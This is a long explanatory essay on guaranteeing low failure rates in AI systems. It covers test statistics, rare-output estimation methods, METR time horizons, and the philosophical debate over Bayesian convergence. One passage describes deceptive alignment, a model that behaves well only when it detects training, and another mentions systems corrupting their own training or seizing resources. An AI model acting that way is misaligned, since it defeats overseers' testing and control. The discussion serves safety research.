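A model with failure rate p passes all N independent tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as for the batteries. A model that fails one time in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. In general, the upper limit at this confidence level is about 3/N, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

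A model that fails six times in a million uses has a 98% chance of passing all of 3,000 tests. It will then almost certainly fail at least once in its next million uses. The tests are more informative about a shorter period of use. Whatever the failure rate, the chance that a model passes all 3,000 tests and then fails at least once in the next 3,000 uses is at most 25%.

Safety tests often record only one answer to each question, although language models usually choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests that were not worded to get round their safeguards. They first recorded one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most probable next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

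| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its errors matter more with many samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the tested model were perfectly safe. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for that model's answers.

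### Failures that happen together

Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a single software update or unusual news event could make many of them fail at once. The table compares three made-up cases, each with a million uses and a one-in-a-million chance of failure per use.

| Pattern of failures | Chance of any failure | Average number of failures if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1.6 |
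| 1,000 uses at a time fail together | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| All uses fail together | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

The expected number of failures is one in each case. Correlation reduces the chance of at least one failure, but makes many more failures happen together when there are any. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the average harm is the same. If a million failures at once would do more than a million times the harm of one, for instance because no working copy is left to take over, correlation increases the average harm.

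Correlation also makes tests less informative. Suppose 3,000 test questions fall into 30 types, and a model fails either all the questions of a type or none. There are then only 30 independent tests, and if the model passes them all, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. Correlation weakens backup checks too. If a model makes a mistake in one case in 1,000, and a second model misses one mistake in 1,000, a mistake gets through in only one case in a million if their errors are independent. If the second model is a copy that makes the same mistakes, it may catch none of them.

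### Low and high stakes

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, call a situation low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little. In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour over a long period is important. When the system makes mistakes, its developers can collect more data and retrain it before the mistakes add up to serious harm.

One formal version of the low-stakes goal compares the system with an aligned one, which acts as people intend. Suppose a single decision can lose at most ρ, and the developers can retrain the system on each decision's result within k further decisions. The aim is to keep total regret over T decisions to at most order

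ρk√T

If ρ is $1 and k is 100, the bound is $100,000 over a million decisions, or 10 cents per decision, ignoring constants. Over 100 million decisions, it is 1 cent per decision. But if a single decision could lose $10 billion, the bound would be too large to be useful.

The argument for this bound splits total regret into the loss from each decision, assuming the system acts as intended afterward. Online learning methods like the one in Steinhardt's horse-racing example can keep the sum of these losses to order √T if the loss function is convex. Neural networks do not satisfy this condition, so for them the bound is a conjecture supported by experience. The argument also assumes that developers can measure how good each decision was, but this measurement may take years.

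A system can be unsafe even when each decision is low-stakes, because people may fail to understand what it is doing, and many small decisions could together cause great harm. The low-stakes assumption excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize control of resources.

In a high-stakes situation, one failure can do irreversible harm before the policy can be retrained. A failure rate of one in a million uses might mean one bad email from a program that drafts emails, but a program that controls the gates of a dam would have a 63% chance of causing a flood within a million uses. As a precaution, the program could ask a person before any high-impact action. But it would have to recognise such actions nearly every time, which is itself a typical-case guarantee, and it is most likely to miss them in unfamiliar conditions.

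### Other reasons to consider the worst case

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives several reasons to worry about behaviour too rare to appear in training. A deployed model may receive far more inputs than it did in training, and an adversary or a change in conditions may make the rare inputs common. A model might also look for signs that it is still in training and behave well only then, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. Such a model could pass any number of ordinary tests. The 3/N limit would not apply, because the tests would not sample the conditions in which the model is used.

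A researcher may also assume the worst case because the average case is hard to define. Nobody has a well-supported probability distribution over the kinds of AI system that training could produce. A method that works for all of them does not need such a distribution, but it may be harder to find or may not exist.

In an online discussion of worst-case thinking in alignment, one contributor proposed quantile performance as a standard between typical-case and worst-case performance. Engineers who run large websites use it when they track, say, the time within which 99% of pages load. The contributor thought theorists had neglected this standard, except in work such as PAC learning.

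But a slow page is a low-stakes failure, and a 99.9% standard for each use would allow 1,000 failures in a million uses. A quantile standard suits high stakes better if it applies to the whole period of use instead of each use. For example, requiring a 99% chance of no disaster in a million independent uses limits the failure rate to one in 100 million per use.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

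Developers can't check such low rates by ordinary testing. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, compared ways of estimating them with far fewer samples, using three small language models with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when a model ranked a particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this happens on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs.

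Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once. To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion would still occur only about four times in that many runs, so the reference values for the rarest events are imprecise.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the failure more common, then corrects for the change:

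Pr[failure] = average over inputs x from q of (p(x)/q(x)) × (1 if x causes a failure, otherwise 0)

where p is the original distribution. Suppose a model fails only when the first word is "zebra", which has a probability of one in a million. The tester can draw inputs that start with "zebra" half the time and count each failure as 1/500,000. A thousand samples then give about 500 failures and an estimate close to one in a million.

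Wu and Hilton's two versions of this method use the model's gradients, which indicate how changing a token would affect the output, to find inputs that make the failure more likely. Both did better than the methods that do not search for failures. The best of the methods without a search, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal state on each input just before the model chooses a token. It splits each state into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. QLD can make about 4.3 billion artificial states from 65,536 real ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

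QLD has the advantage of not needing to find an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Searching for an input that produces a particular code is practically hopeless, but it is easy to estimate the code's probability by treating the output as random.

This work is still far from predicting real accidents. Each failure was a single token, which developers could simply block, and the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens instead of normal text. Wu and Hilton also adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not know in practice.

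### Two later approaches

Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, without this adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often estimate zero for the rarest tokens. Their own method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It starts with typical internal states and keeps those in which the target token comes closest to having the highest score. It copies these states, changes the copies slightly at random, and repeats the process with a higher threshold until the target token has the highest score. The estimate is the product of the fractions of states that pass each threshold. If half pass each time, 30 rounds reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion.

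On the same models, this method was more accurate than QLD when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, except for a near tie on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The new method depends on a fitted distribution of internal states, and it sometimes greatly underestimated the risk where the fit was poor.

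Hilton and other researchers at the Alignment Research Center have since developed a method that runs no samples through the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from the means, variances and higher-order statistics of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. It still outperformed the alternatives for probabilities down to about one in 57 million.

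These were simple networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Trained networks have structure that the calculation does not account for, and extending the method to them is an open problem. If that were solved, developers could train a model to avoid a rare disaster that had never appeared in a sample.

### Rare answers to ordinary questions

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question. They create an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal states in a direction associated with harmful answers. They then sample answers from this version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance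 of including a harmful answer.

These estimates were compared with results from 10,000 ordinary samples, but only for questions where those samples contained at least one harmful answer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for estimates far below one in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying.

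Small changes of wording had large effects on the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For a question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that one model's chance of answering harmfully was about one in a million, but 19% for one paraphrase. A developer who tested only the original question would have no reason to expect this.

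### Extrapolating from the riskiest questions

A developer also needs to know about questions that nobody has asked yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest questions in a test set. They write p for the probability that a question produces the harmful behaviour, and fit a straight line to the ten highest values of

−ln(−ln p)

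against the logarithm of how rare such high-risk questions are. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, shows that this relationship is approximately linear in the tail for many distributions.

In a made-up example, the riskiest question in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 100 million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest question in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 once in ten. A developer who asked each of 1,000 test questions once would probably see no harmful answers, but could use the probabilities for those questions to predict that some later question will produce them regularly.

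Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each question once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance that an AI system gives at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single question is very risky. For example, if each of 100,000 questions independently has a one in 50,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%.

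They tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. On average, they were wrong by a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

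Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues instead used their estimates for whole answers. They made forecasts from a random 30% of their paraphrased requests, and the forecasts were close when tested on the other 70%. But paraphrases of the same request could fall in both groups, so this was an easier test than predicting the risk from new requests.

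Both sets of forecasts assume that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts against people who change their questions in response to the model's answers, or on deployments more than 1,000 times as large as the test. They limited the size so that they could check the results, but forecasting failures for a model that answers a billion questions a day would require extrapolating much further.

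### Task length and reliability

How reliable an AI system has to be also affects how long a task one can give it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks at which the system succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% and 80% horizons both come from a single curve fitted to the system's results on tasks of different lengths.

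A 50% success rate can be enough if failures do little harm and are easy to notice. If attempts are independent, the user needs two on average to get a success. But if a project consists of ten tasks and nobody checks the results, a system that succeeds at 80% of tasks completes the whole project only 11% of the time. A 90% chance of completing it requires 99% success on each task.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, as about 12 hours. The table shows what the horizons could be at higher success rates, using two made-up curves of the kind METR uses. Doubling the task length halves the odds of success on the steeper curve and cuts them by a third on the flatter one.

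| Required success rate | Steeper curve | Flatter curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 67 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 17 seconds |

The slope of the curve therefore matters a lot to anyone who needs high reliability, but it is hard to estimate. METR (2026) warns that failures on very easy tasks tend to make the fitted curve too flat, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR's 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates, and Metavert infers that the ratio between them is not shrinking as models improve.

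The horizons are also uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, so the true horizons may be shorter. Most of the tasks involve software and research. In a separate note, METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

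METR's tests include only about 230 tasks, too few to establish the very low failure rates that high-stakes uses require. Even if a system attempted each task once and succeeded at all of them, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on such tasks was below 1.3%.

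## Whether a rational learner may set atypical data aside

The typical-case guarantees discussed so far allow a small but positive failure probability. In the philosophy of inductive inference, the best-known guarantee has a failure probability of exactly zero. This is still weaker than a worst-case guarantee, because for some questions there are realisations on which the learner never settles on the truth. Philosophers disagree about whether the learner may ignore these realisations.

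### Updating on an endless sequence

A realisation in this literature is usually an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, called a data stream, which the learner sees one digit at a time. In a made-up example, a device prints a digit every second, and an engineer thinks it equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound device prints 0 or 1 with equal probability each time. A faulty one does the same until it jams, and then prints only 0s. Before each digit, a faulty device that hasn't yet jammed has a 10% chance of jamming. The engineer wants to know whether the digits will all be 0 from some point on.

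A Bayesian learner has a prior P over data streams. After the digits x₁, …, xₙ, her probability for a hypothesis H is

P(H | x₁…xₙ) = P(H is true and the stream begins x₁…xₙ) / P(the stream begins x₁…xₙ)

The engineer starts with H at 50%, because a faulty device will jam with probability one and a sound one will keep printing 1s with probability one. If she sees a 1 in place m, she knows the device has not jammed so far, so her odds on H become 0.9ᵐ to 1. The next r places, if all zeros, multiply these odds by (2ʳ⁺¹ + 9 × 0.9ʳ)/11. A 1 in the 100th place leaves odds of about 1 to 38,000, but 18 zeros right after it would bring H back up to 56%.

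### The convergence theorem

Paul Lévy in 1937 and Joseph Doob in 1953 proved theorems which imply that a Bayesian learner expects to find the truth. For every hypothesis H to which the prior assigns a probability,

P(the learner's probability for H tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false) = 1

The streams on which this does not happen form the failure set, which therefore has probability zero under the learner's own prior.

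The proof approximates H with an event A that depends only on the first m digits and agrees with H except with probability ε, which can be any positive number. After m digits the learner knows whether A is true, so her probability for H is close to 1 if A is true and close to 0 if it is false, with an error no larger than her current probability that A and H disagree. That probability has a mean of ε at every stage, so by a stronger form of Markov's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches √ε is at most √ε. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − √ε − ε, her probability for H stays within √ε of the truth from the m-th digit on. For ε = 0.0001, this means within 0.01 of the truth with probability of nearly 99%. Letting ε shrink to zero gives the theorem.

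Both probabilities in the theorem come from the learner's prior. Someone who is certain that a coin has a one-in-three chance of heads is also certain that her view is correct, and no data will change her mind. In *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity*, Nielsen recounts the complaint of Glymour, Earman and others that such theorems describe how Bayesians believe their opinions will behave, not how they will actually behave. Brian Skyrms's reply, which Zaffora Blando (2024) recounts in *Pride and Probability*, is that a learner has no reason to worry about the failure set because she herself assigns it probability zero, but that reply will not reassure someone with a different prior.

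The probability that a learner will find the truth can also be calculated from the true chances instead of her own prior. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reports David Freedman's 1963 results on this question. If a repeated process has finitely many possible outcomes, like a coin or a die, the learner finds the true chances with probability one whenever her prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of them. If it has infinitely many, as with the number of calls to an office in an hour, some priors meet this condition and still lead the learner to become certain of a particular false hypothesis.

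### Two meanings of "negligible"

A set with probability zero under one prior can have probability one under another. In topology, a set can be called small without using a prior. A set of streams is nowhere dense if every finite string can be extended to a longer string that no stream in the set begins with. For example, the set of streams that never contain ten 1s in a row is nowhere dense, because one can add ten 1s to any string. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and its complement is comeagre. Philosophers in this debate often call comeagre sets "typical", but this use of the word has nothing to do with probability.

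Meagre sets can also be characterised by a game in which two players take turns forever, each adding a finite block of digits to a string. A set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that keeps the resulting infinite string out of the set, whatever the first player does.

By the law of large numbers, a fair coin produces with probability one a stream in which the frequency of 1s tends to one half. But the set of such streams is meagre. If the string has 10 digits, the second player can add 90 zeros, which brings the frequency of 1s to at most 10%, and then 900 ones, which brings it to at least 90%. Repeating this in the same proportions on every turn keeps the frequency from settling. If the player also makes the blocks ever longer relative to the string, the frequency swings between values as close as desired to 0 and 1. The streams that behave this way therefore form a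 comeagre set, although a fair coin produces one with probability zero.

The two senses differ because the topological one depends only on which continuations are possible. A fair coin would produce the player's first block with probability 2⁻⁹⁹⁰, but in the game that block is as good a move as any other.

### Belot's objection

Belot argues that the convergence theorem is an embarrassment for Bayesians. In the engineer's case, his argument runs as follows:

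1. Any finite string could belong to a stream that ends in 0s or to one that does not.
2. The engineer is open-minded about H, in the sense that after any string, some further digits would raise her probability for H to at least one half and others would lower it below one half.
3. Someone who knows her prior could therefore make her change her mind forever. After a 1 in the 100th place, 18 zeros bring her above one half. A 1 in the 119th place then lowers her odds to about 1 to 280,000, and 21 more zeros bring her above one half again. The stream contains infinitely many 1s, so H is false, but she never settles on this answer.
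4. The second player in the game can always do this, so the streams on which she fails form a comeagre set.
5. By the convergence theorem, she must give this set a probability of zero.

The fourth step applies to any open-minded method, Bayesian or not. Belot objects to the fifth step. A sensible person might choose the best prior she can find and still think she has some chance of failing, but the theorem makes this combination incoherent. Changing the prior to give some weight to the streams that would have defeated her does not help, because other streams will then defeat her. Belot calls this compulsory confidence "orgulity", an old word for pride.

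He considers two replies. The first is that the learner may dismiss the failure set as a sceptical fantasy, like the idea that the world is a dream. But nothing about these streams is hidden, since every false hypothesis about which stream she is observing eventually conflicts with a digit she sees. The second is that she should not be open-minded. Someone recording the tumbling of a possibly chaotic moon would then have to believe that some finite record could settle forever whether its motion is periodic, which seems unreasonable.

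Topological size can be a poor measure of reliability, which weakens the argument. Another engineer, who is certain that the device is sound, always gives H a probability of zero. She fails only on streams that end in 0s, and these form a meagre set. By Belot's measure she does better than the open-minded engineer, even though she could never detect a jam. Nielsen and Stewart defend a version of Belot's argument in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), but they agree that it needs an account of when and why confidence should follow topological size.

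### Success on every data stream

Kevin Kelly's *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) belongs to formal learning theory, which judges methods without using probabilities. A method solves a problem only if it reaches the truth on every data stream that the problem allows. To decide a question in the limit, a method must give the right answer from some point on, though the learner need not know when she has reached that point.

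A worst-case standard, such as being eventually right on every possible stream of data, can favour a simple rule over a Bayesian one. Suppose the question is whether a 1 will ever appear in a stream of binary digits. A learner who answers "no" until she sees a 1, and "yes" from then on, is eventually right on every stream. A Bayesian with a fair-coin prior gives "yes" a probability of one from the start and never lowers it, even if every digit is 0.

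But the standard rules out much of what people ordinarily count as learning. No method can decide in the limit whether the digits will eventually all be 0, because the trick in Belot's third step works against any method. Nor can any method decide in the limit whether the frequency of 1s tends to one half, since any string can continue with alternating 0s and 1s or with 0s alone. Nobody can even learn a coin's bias from its tosses if the problem allows every stream the coin could produce, because a fair coin could land heads every time.

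The engineer can recover such knowledge by accepting a weaker kind of success. For example, she can say "jammed" whenever the latest digit is 0 and "not jammed" whenever it is 1. She will eventually settle on "jammed" if and only if the digits are all 0 from some point on. This rule verifies H in the limit, but she can never be sure that her current answer is final.

The other way is to allow fewer streams. If the maker promises that a working device never prints 100 zeros in a row, the engineer can wait for 100 zeros before declaring a device faulty. But a working device in the example could print them, with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ starting from any given position. If such streams are excluded because they are this improbable, the engineer is setting improbable data aside as the Bayesian does, but without stating a probability.

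### What an infinite stream represents

Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies to Belot that nobody ever sees an infinite stream. Infinite streams idealise long finite records with no fixed limit on their length. If the data stopped after a million digits, a learner would by then know whether each hypothesis about those digits was true, and nobody would call her arrogant for expecting this.

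He also denies that open-mindedness is always a virtue. No prior can be open-minded about every hypothesis, because there are uncountably many single streams and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. Closed-mindedness can also be quite reasonable. Suppose a learner thinks that a coin's chance of heads is some fraction, and gives positive probability to each fraction from 0 to 1. Her prior seems respectable, yet after seeing just one head and one tail, she is certain that the coin will not eventually land the same way every time in an infinite sequence of tosses.

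Huttegger proposes treating two hypotheses as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero. A hypothesis and the prediction that the learner will become certain of it then count as the same, so there is no separate failure set. But this assumes the point in dispute, because which sets have probability zero depends on the probability distribution, and Belot asks why a learner should be so sure of hers.

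In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Huttegger says that his earlier approach explains away distinctions that only an infinite stream could reveal, and he tries the opposite approach. Suppose a fair coin will be tossed a million times. A learner's probability that the last toss is heads stays at 50% until she sees that toss, so no shorter record brings her closer to the truth. Instead of a million tosses, Huttegger works with a number of tosses greater than any ordinary whole number. He proves that if a learner thinks finite evidence cannot approximate the truth about some hypothesis, she must assign positive probability to not converging to that truth.

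A learner can be modest without changing the ordinary rules for finite probabilities. She can be confident about questions that long records will nearly settle and doubtful about the rest. Which questions fall into each group depends on her prior, so an onlooker may disagree with her about where modesty is appropriate.

### Giving up countable additivity

The convergence theorem assumes countable additivity, the rule that if no two events in an infinite sequence can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Bruno de Finetti rejected this as a requirement of rationality because it rules out a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. The tickets' probabilities would have to sum to one, but they sum to infinity if every ticket has the same positive probability and to zero if every ticket has probability zero. Finite additivity applies the rule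 only to finitely many events at a time, so each ticket can have probability zero while some ticket still wins with probability one.

Elga (2015) argues in *Bayesian humility* that Belot's objection has no force against Bayesians who follow de Finetti, because they may doubt that they will converge to the truth, or even be certain that they won't. Suppose a coin starts with a 90% or a 10% chance of heads, each equally likely, and switches to the other after N tosses, where N is drawn from a fair lottery over the whole numbers. Any particular N has probability zero, so however many tosses the learner has seen, she is certain that the switch is still to come.

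The learner wants to know whether the frequency of heads will tend to 90%. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, the odds that the coin started with a 90% chance of heads are more than 10⁷⁶ to 1, so she is almost certain that it will switch to 10% and that the answer is no. The switch happens after finitely many tosses, because N is a whole number. From then on, she gradually mistakes the coin's final chance of heads for its original one, and her probability for the wrong answer approaches one. Before the first toss, she assigns probability one to this outcome.

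Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues criticised both Belot and Elga in a 2018 paper. On their reading, Belot requires a learner not to give probability one to a meagre set. This would make it irrational for her to treat a coin as fair, because she would then be certain that the frequency of heads tends to one half, and the sequences for which it does form a meagre set. A stricter rule, that every meagre set must have probability zero, would make her certain that the frequency is chaotic. They also complained that Elga's learner is modest about one hypothesis but not about others.

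Nielsen and Stewart reply that Belot needs only the much weaker premise that modesty should be permissible in some circumstances, just as de Finetti wanted to permit belief in the fair lottery without requiring it. Nielsen and Stewart also extend Elga's result by showing that, for any prior, there is a finitely additive prior that agrees with it on the probability of every finite string but gives every comeagre set probability one. This second prior therefore gives positive probability to any comeagre set on which it fails.

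Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, deny that a learner shows modesty by admitting at the outset that she might fail, because the admission has no influence on what she does. They call a data stream deceptive if her probability for a false hypothesis tends to one, or her probability for a true one tends to zero. She cannot tell this certainty from certainty of the truth, so if she has to make a series of decisions that depend on the hypothesis, she will bet just as heavily on a false conclusion as on a true one.

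They apply this to a learner of the kind Nielsen and Stewart describe. She might start with a 20% probability that the frequency is chaotic, but on every stream except one, that probability falls to zero after finitely many digits and stays there. On almost every chaotic stream, she therefore becomes certain that the frequency is not chaotic. A learner who instead gives every comeagre set a probability of one is certain of chaos whatever she observes, even if the frequency of 1s has stayed near one half for a billion digits.

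Dropping countable additivity can also leave a learner permanently uncertain rather than deceived. Suppose a coin with a 90% chance of heads is equally likely to stay as it is or to land only tails after N tosses, with N again drawn from the lottery. The learner's probability that the frequency of heads tends to 90% then stays at exactly 50% forever. Gong and colleagues note that a version of Elga's example by Cisewski and colleagues has this feature. This learner is never falsely certain, so their argument does not apply to her. Her beliefs are consistent, but even a billion tails in a row would leave her at 50%, because her prior gives no weight to the possibility that the switch has already happened.

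### Which questions the objection affects

Zaffora Blando asks how many questions Belot's argument covers, leaving aside whether he is right. She considers priors that give every finite string a positive probability. If finitely many digits always settle a question, a learner with such a prior finds the truth on every stream. If finitely many digits always settle it when the answer is yes, or always when the answer is no, the learner succeeds on all but a meagre set of streams. For example, a learner asking whether a 1 will ever appear can fail only on the stream of all 0s. The result also covers every question that some method can decide in the limit.

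With more complex questions, success can be topologically rare. Zaffora Blando proves that for any such computable prior, there is a question on which the learner succeeds only on a meagre set of data streams. Some of these questions are ordinary. Suppose a learner thinks every bias of a coin is equally likely and wants to know whether the frequency of 1s will settle between 0.4 and 0.6. Her probability keeps swinging from near 0 to near 1 and back on a chaotic stream, and the chaotic streams are comeagre.

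| Question | Can some method succeed on every stream? | Where a Bayesian learner succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Is the third digit a 1? | Yes | Every stream |
| Will a 1 ever appear? | Yes | All but a meagre set |
| Will the digits eventually all be 0? | No | Only a meagre set, if she is open-minded |
| Will the frequency of 1s settle between 0.4 and 0.6? | No | Only a meagre set, if she thinks all biases equally likely |

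Saying that a learner succeeds with probability one, or on a comeagre set of streams, does not identify any particular stream on which it succeeds. Zaffora Blando identifies such streams using algorithmic randomness, the theory of what makes a single stream random. In this theory, a stream is random if it has every probability-one property that a computer program can test. Without the restriction to testable properties, no stream of fair coin flips would be random, because each stream lacks the probability-one property of differing from that very stream.

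A stream is Kurtz random, for a given prior, if it has every property of probability one that a program could confirm from finitely many digits. For a fair coin, containing 100 zeros in a row is such a property. There are only countably many programs, so the set of Kurtz-random streams has probability one. Zaffora Blando proves that on each of these streams, the learner finds the truth about any quantity that a program can calculate as accurately as desired from enough digits.

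She also considers 1-generic streams, which form a comeagre set and are defined without reference to a prior. For every property that a program could confirm from finitely many digits, a 1-generic stream either has the property or begins with a finite string that rules it out. A learner whose prior rules out no finite string succeeds on every 1-generic stream for any question that a program can verify or refute from finite data.

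But 1-generic streams do not behave like coin tosses. Any finite string can be extended until the frequency of 1s falls below 1%, and a program can confirm when this happens, so it happens infinitely often on a 1-generic stream. The same is true of rising above 99%. A learner with a fair-coin prior would answer all the simpler questions about such a stream correctly, but she would remain wrongly certain that the frequency of 1s tends to one half. Which streams are good for learning therefore depends on the question, even for the same learner.

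### What remains with finitely many observations

The topological part of Belot's objection does not apply to a policy that makes a fixed number of observations. There are only 2ᵀ strings of T binary digits, and in a finite collection like this, only the empty set is meagre. Countable additivity makes no difference either, because every finitely additive prior over data streams gives finite strings the same probabilities as some countably additive one. If a policy's loss depends only on the first T digits, the two priors therefore imply the same average loss and the same typical-case guarantee.

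The finite bound in the proof of the convergence theorem does carry over, because it is an ordinary typical-case guarantee under the learner's prior. In the engineer's example, one can calculate such a bound directly. If the device is sound, the chance that any 1 after the 100th digit will be followed by enough zeros to bring her back above 50% is less than one in 40,000. The streams on which she fails form a comeagre set, but she is very unlikely to meet one if she is right about how the device works.

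The theorem gives no rate of convergence. If the chance of jamming before each digit is 10%, any 1 at the 44th place or later brings her probability for H below 1%. If the chance is one in a million, the 1 has to appear about 4.6 million digits in or later to do the same. The theorem guarantees success in both cases, but the guarantee is of little use in the second case to someone who has to decide within an hour.

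An adversary can also do harm in a finite time. Belot describes a forecaster who announces the chance of snow each day, in a place where it snows exactly when she has put the chance below 50%. She therefore gives each day's actual weather a probability of at most one half, and would put the chance of 30 such days in a row at less than one in a billion. A forecaster can reasonably ignore this possibility because real weather does not depend on forecasts, but the rock-paper-scissors player cannot, because the opponent runs the same prediction model.
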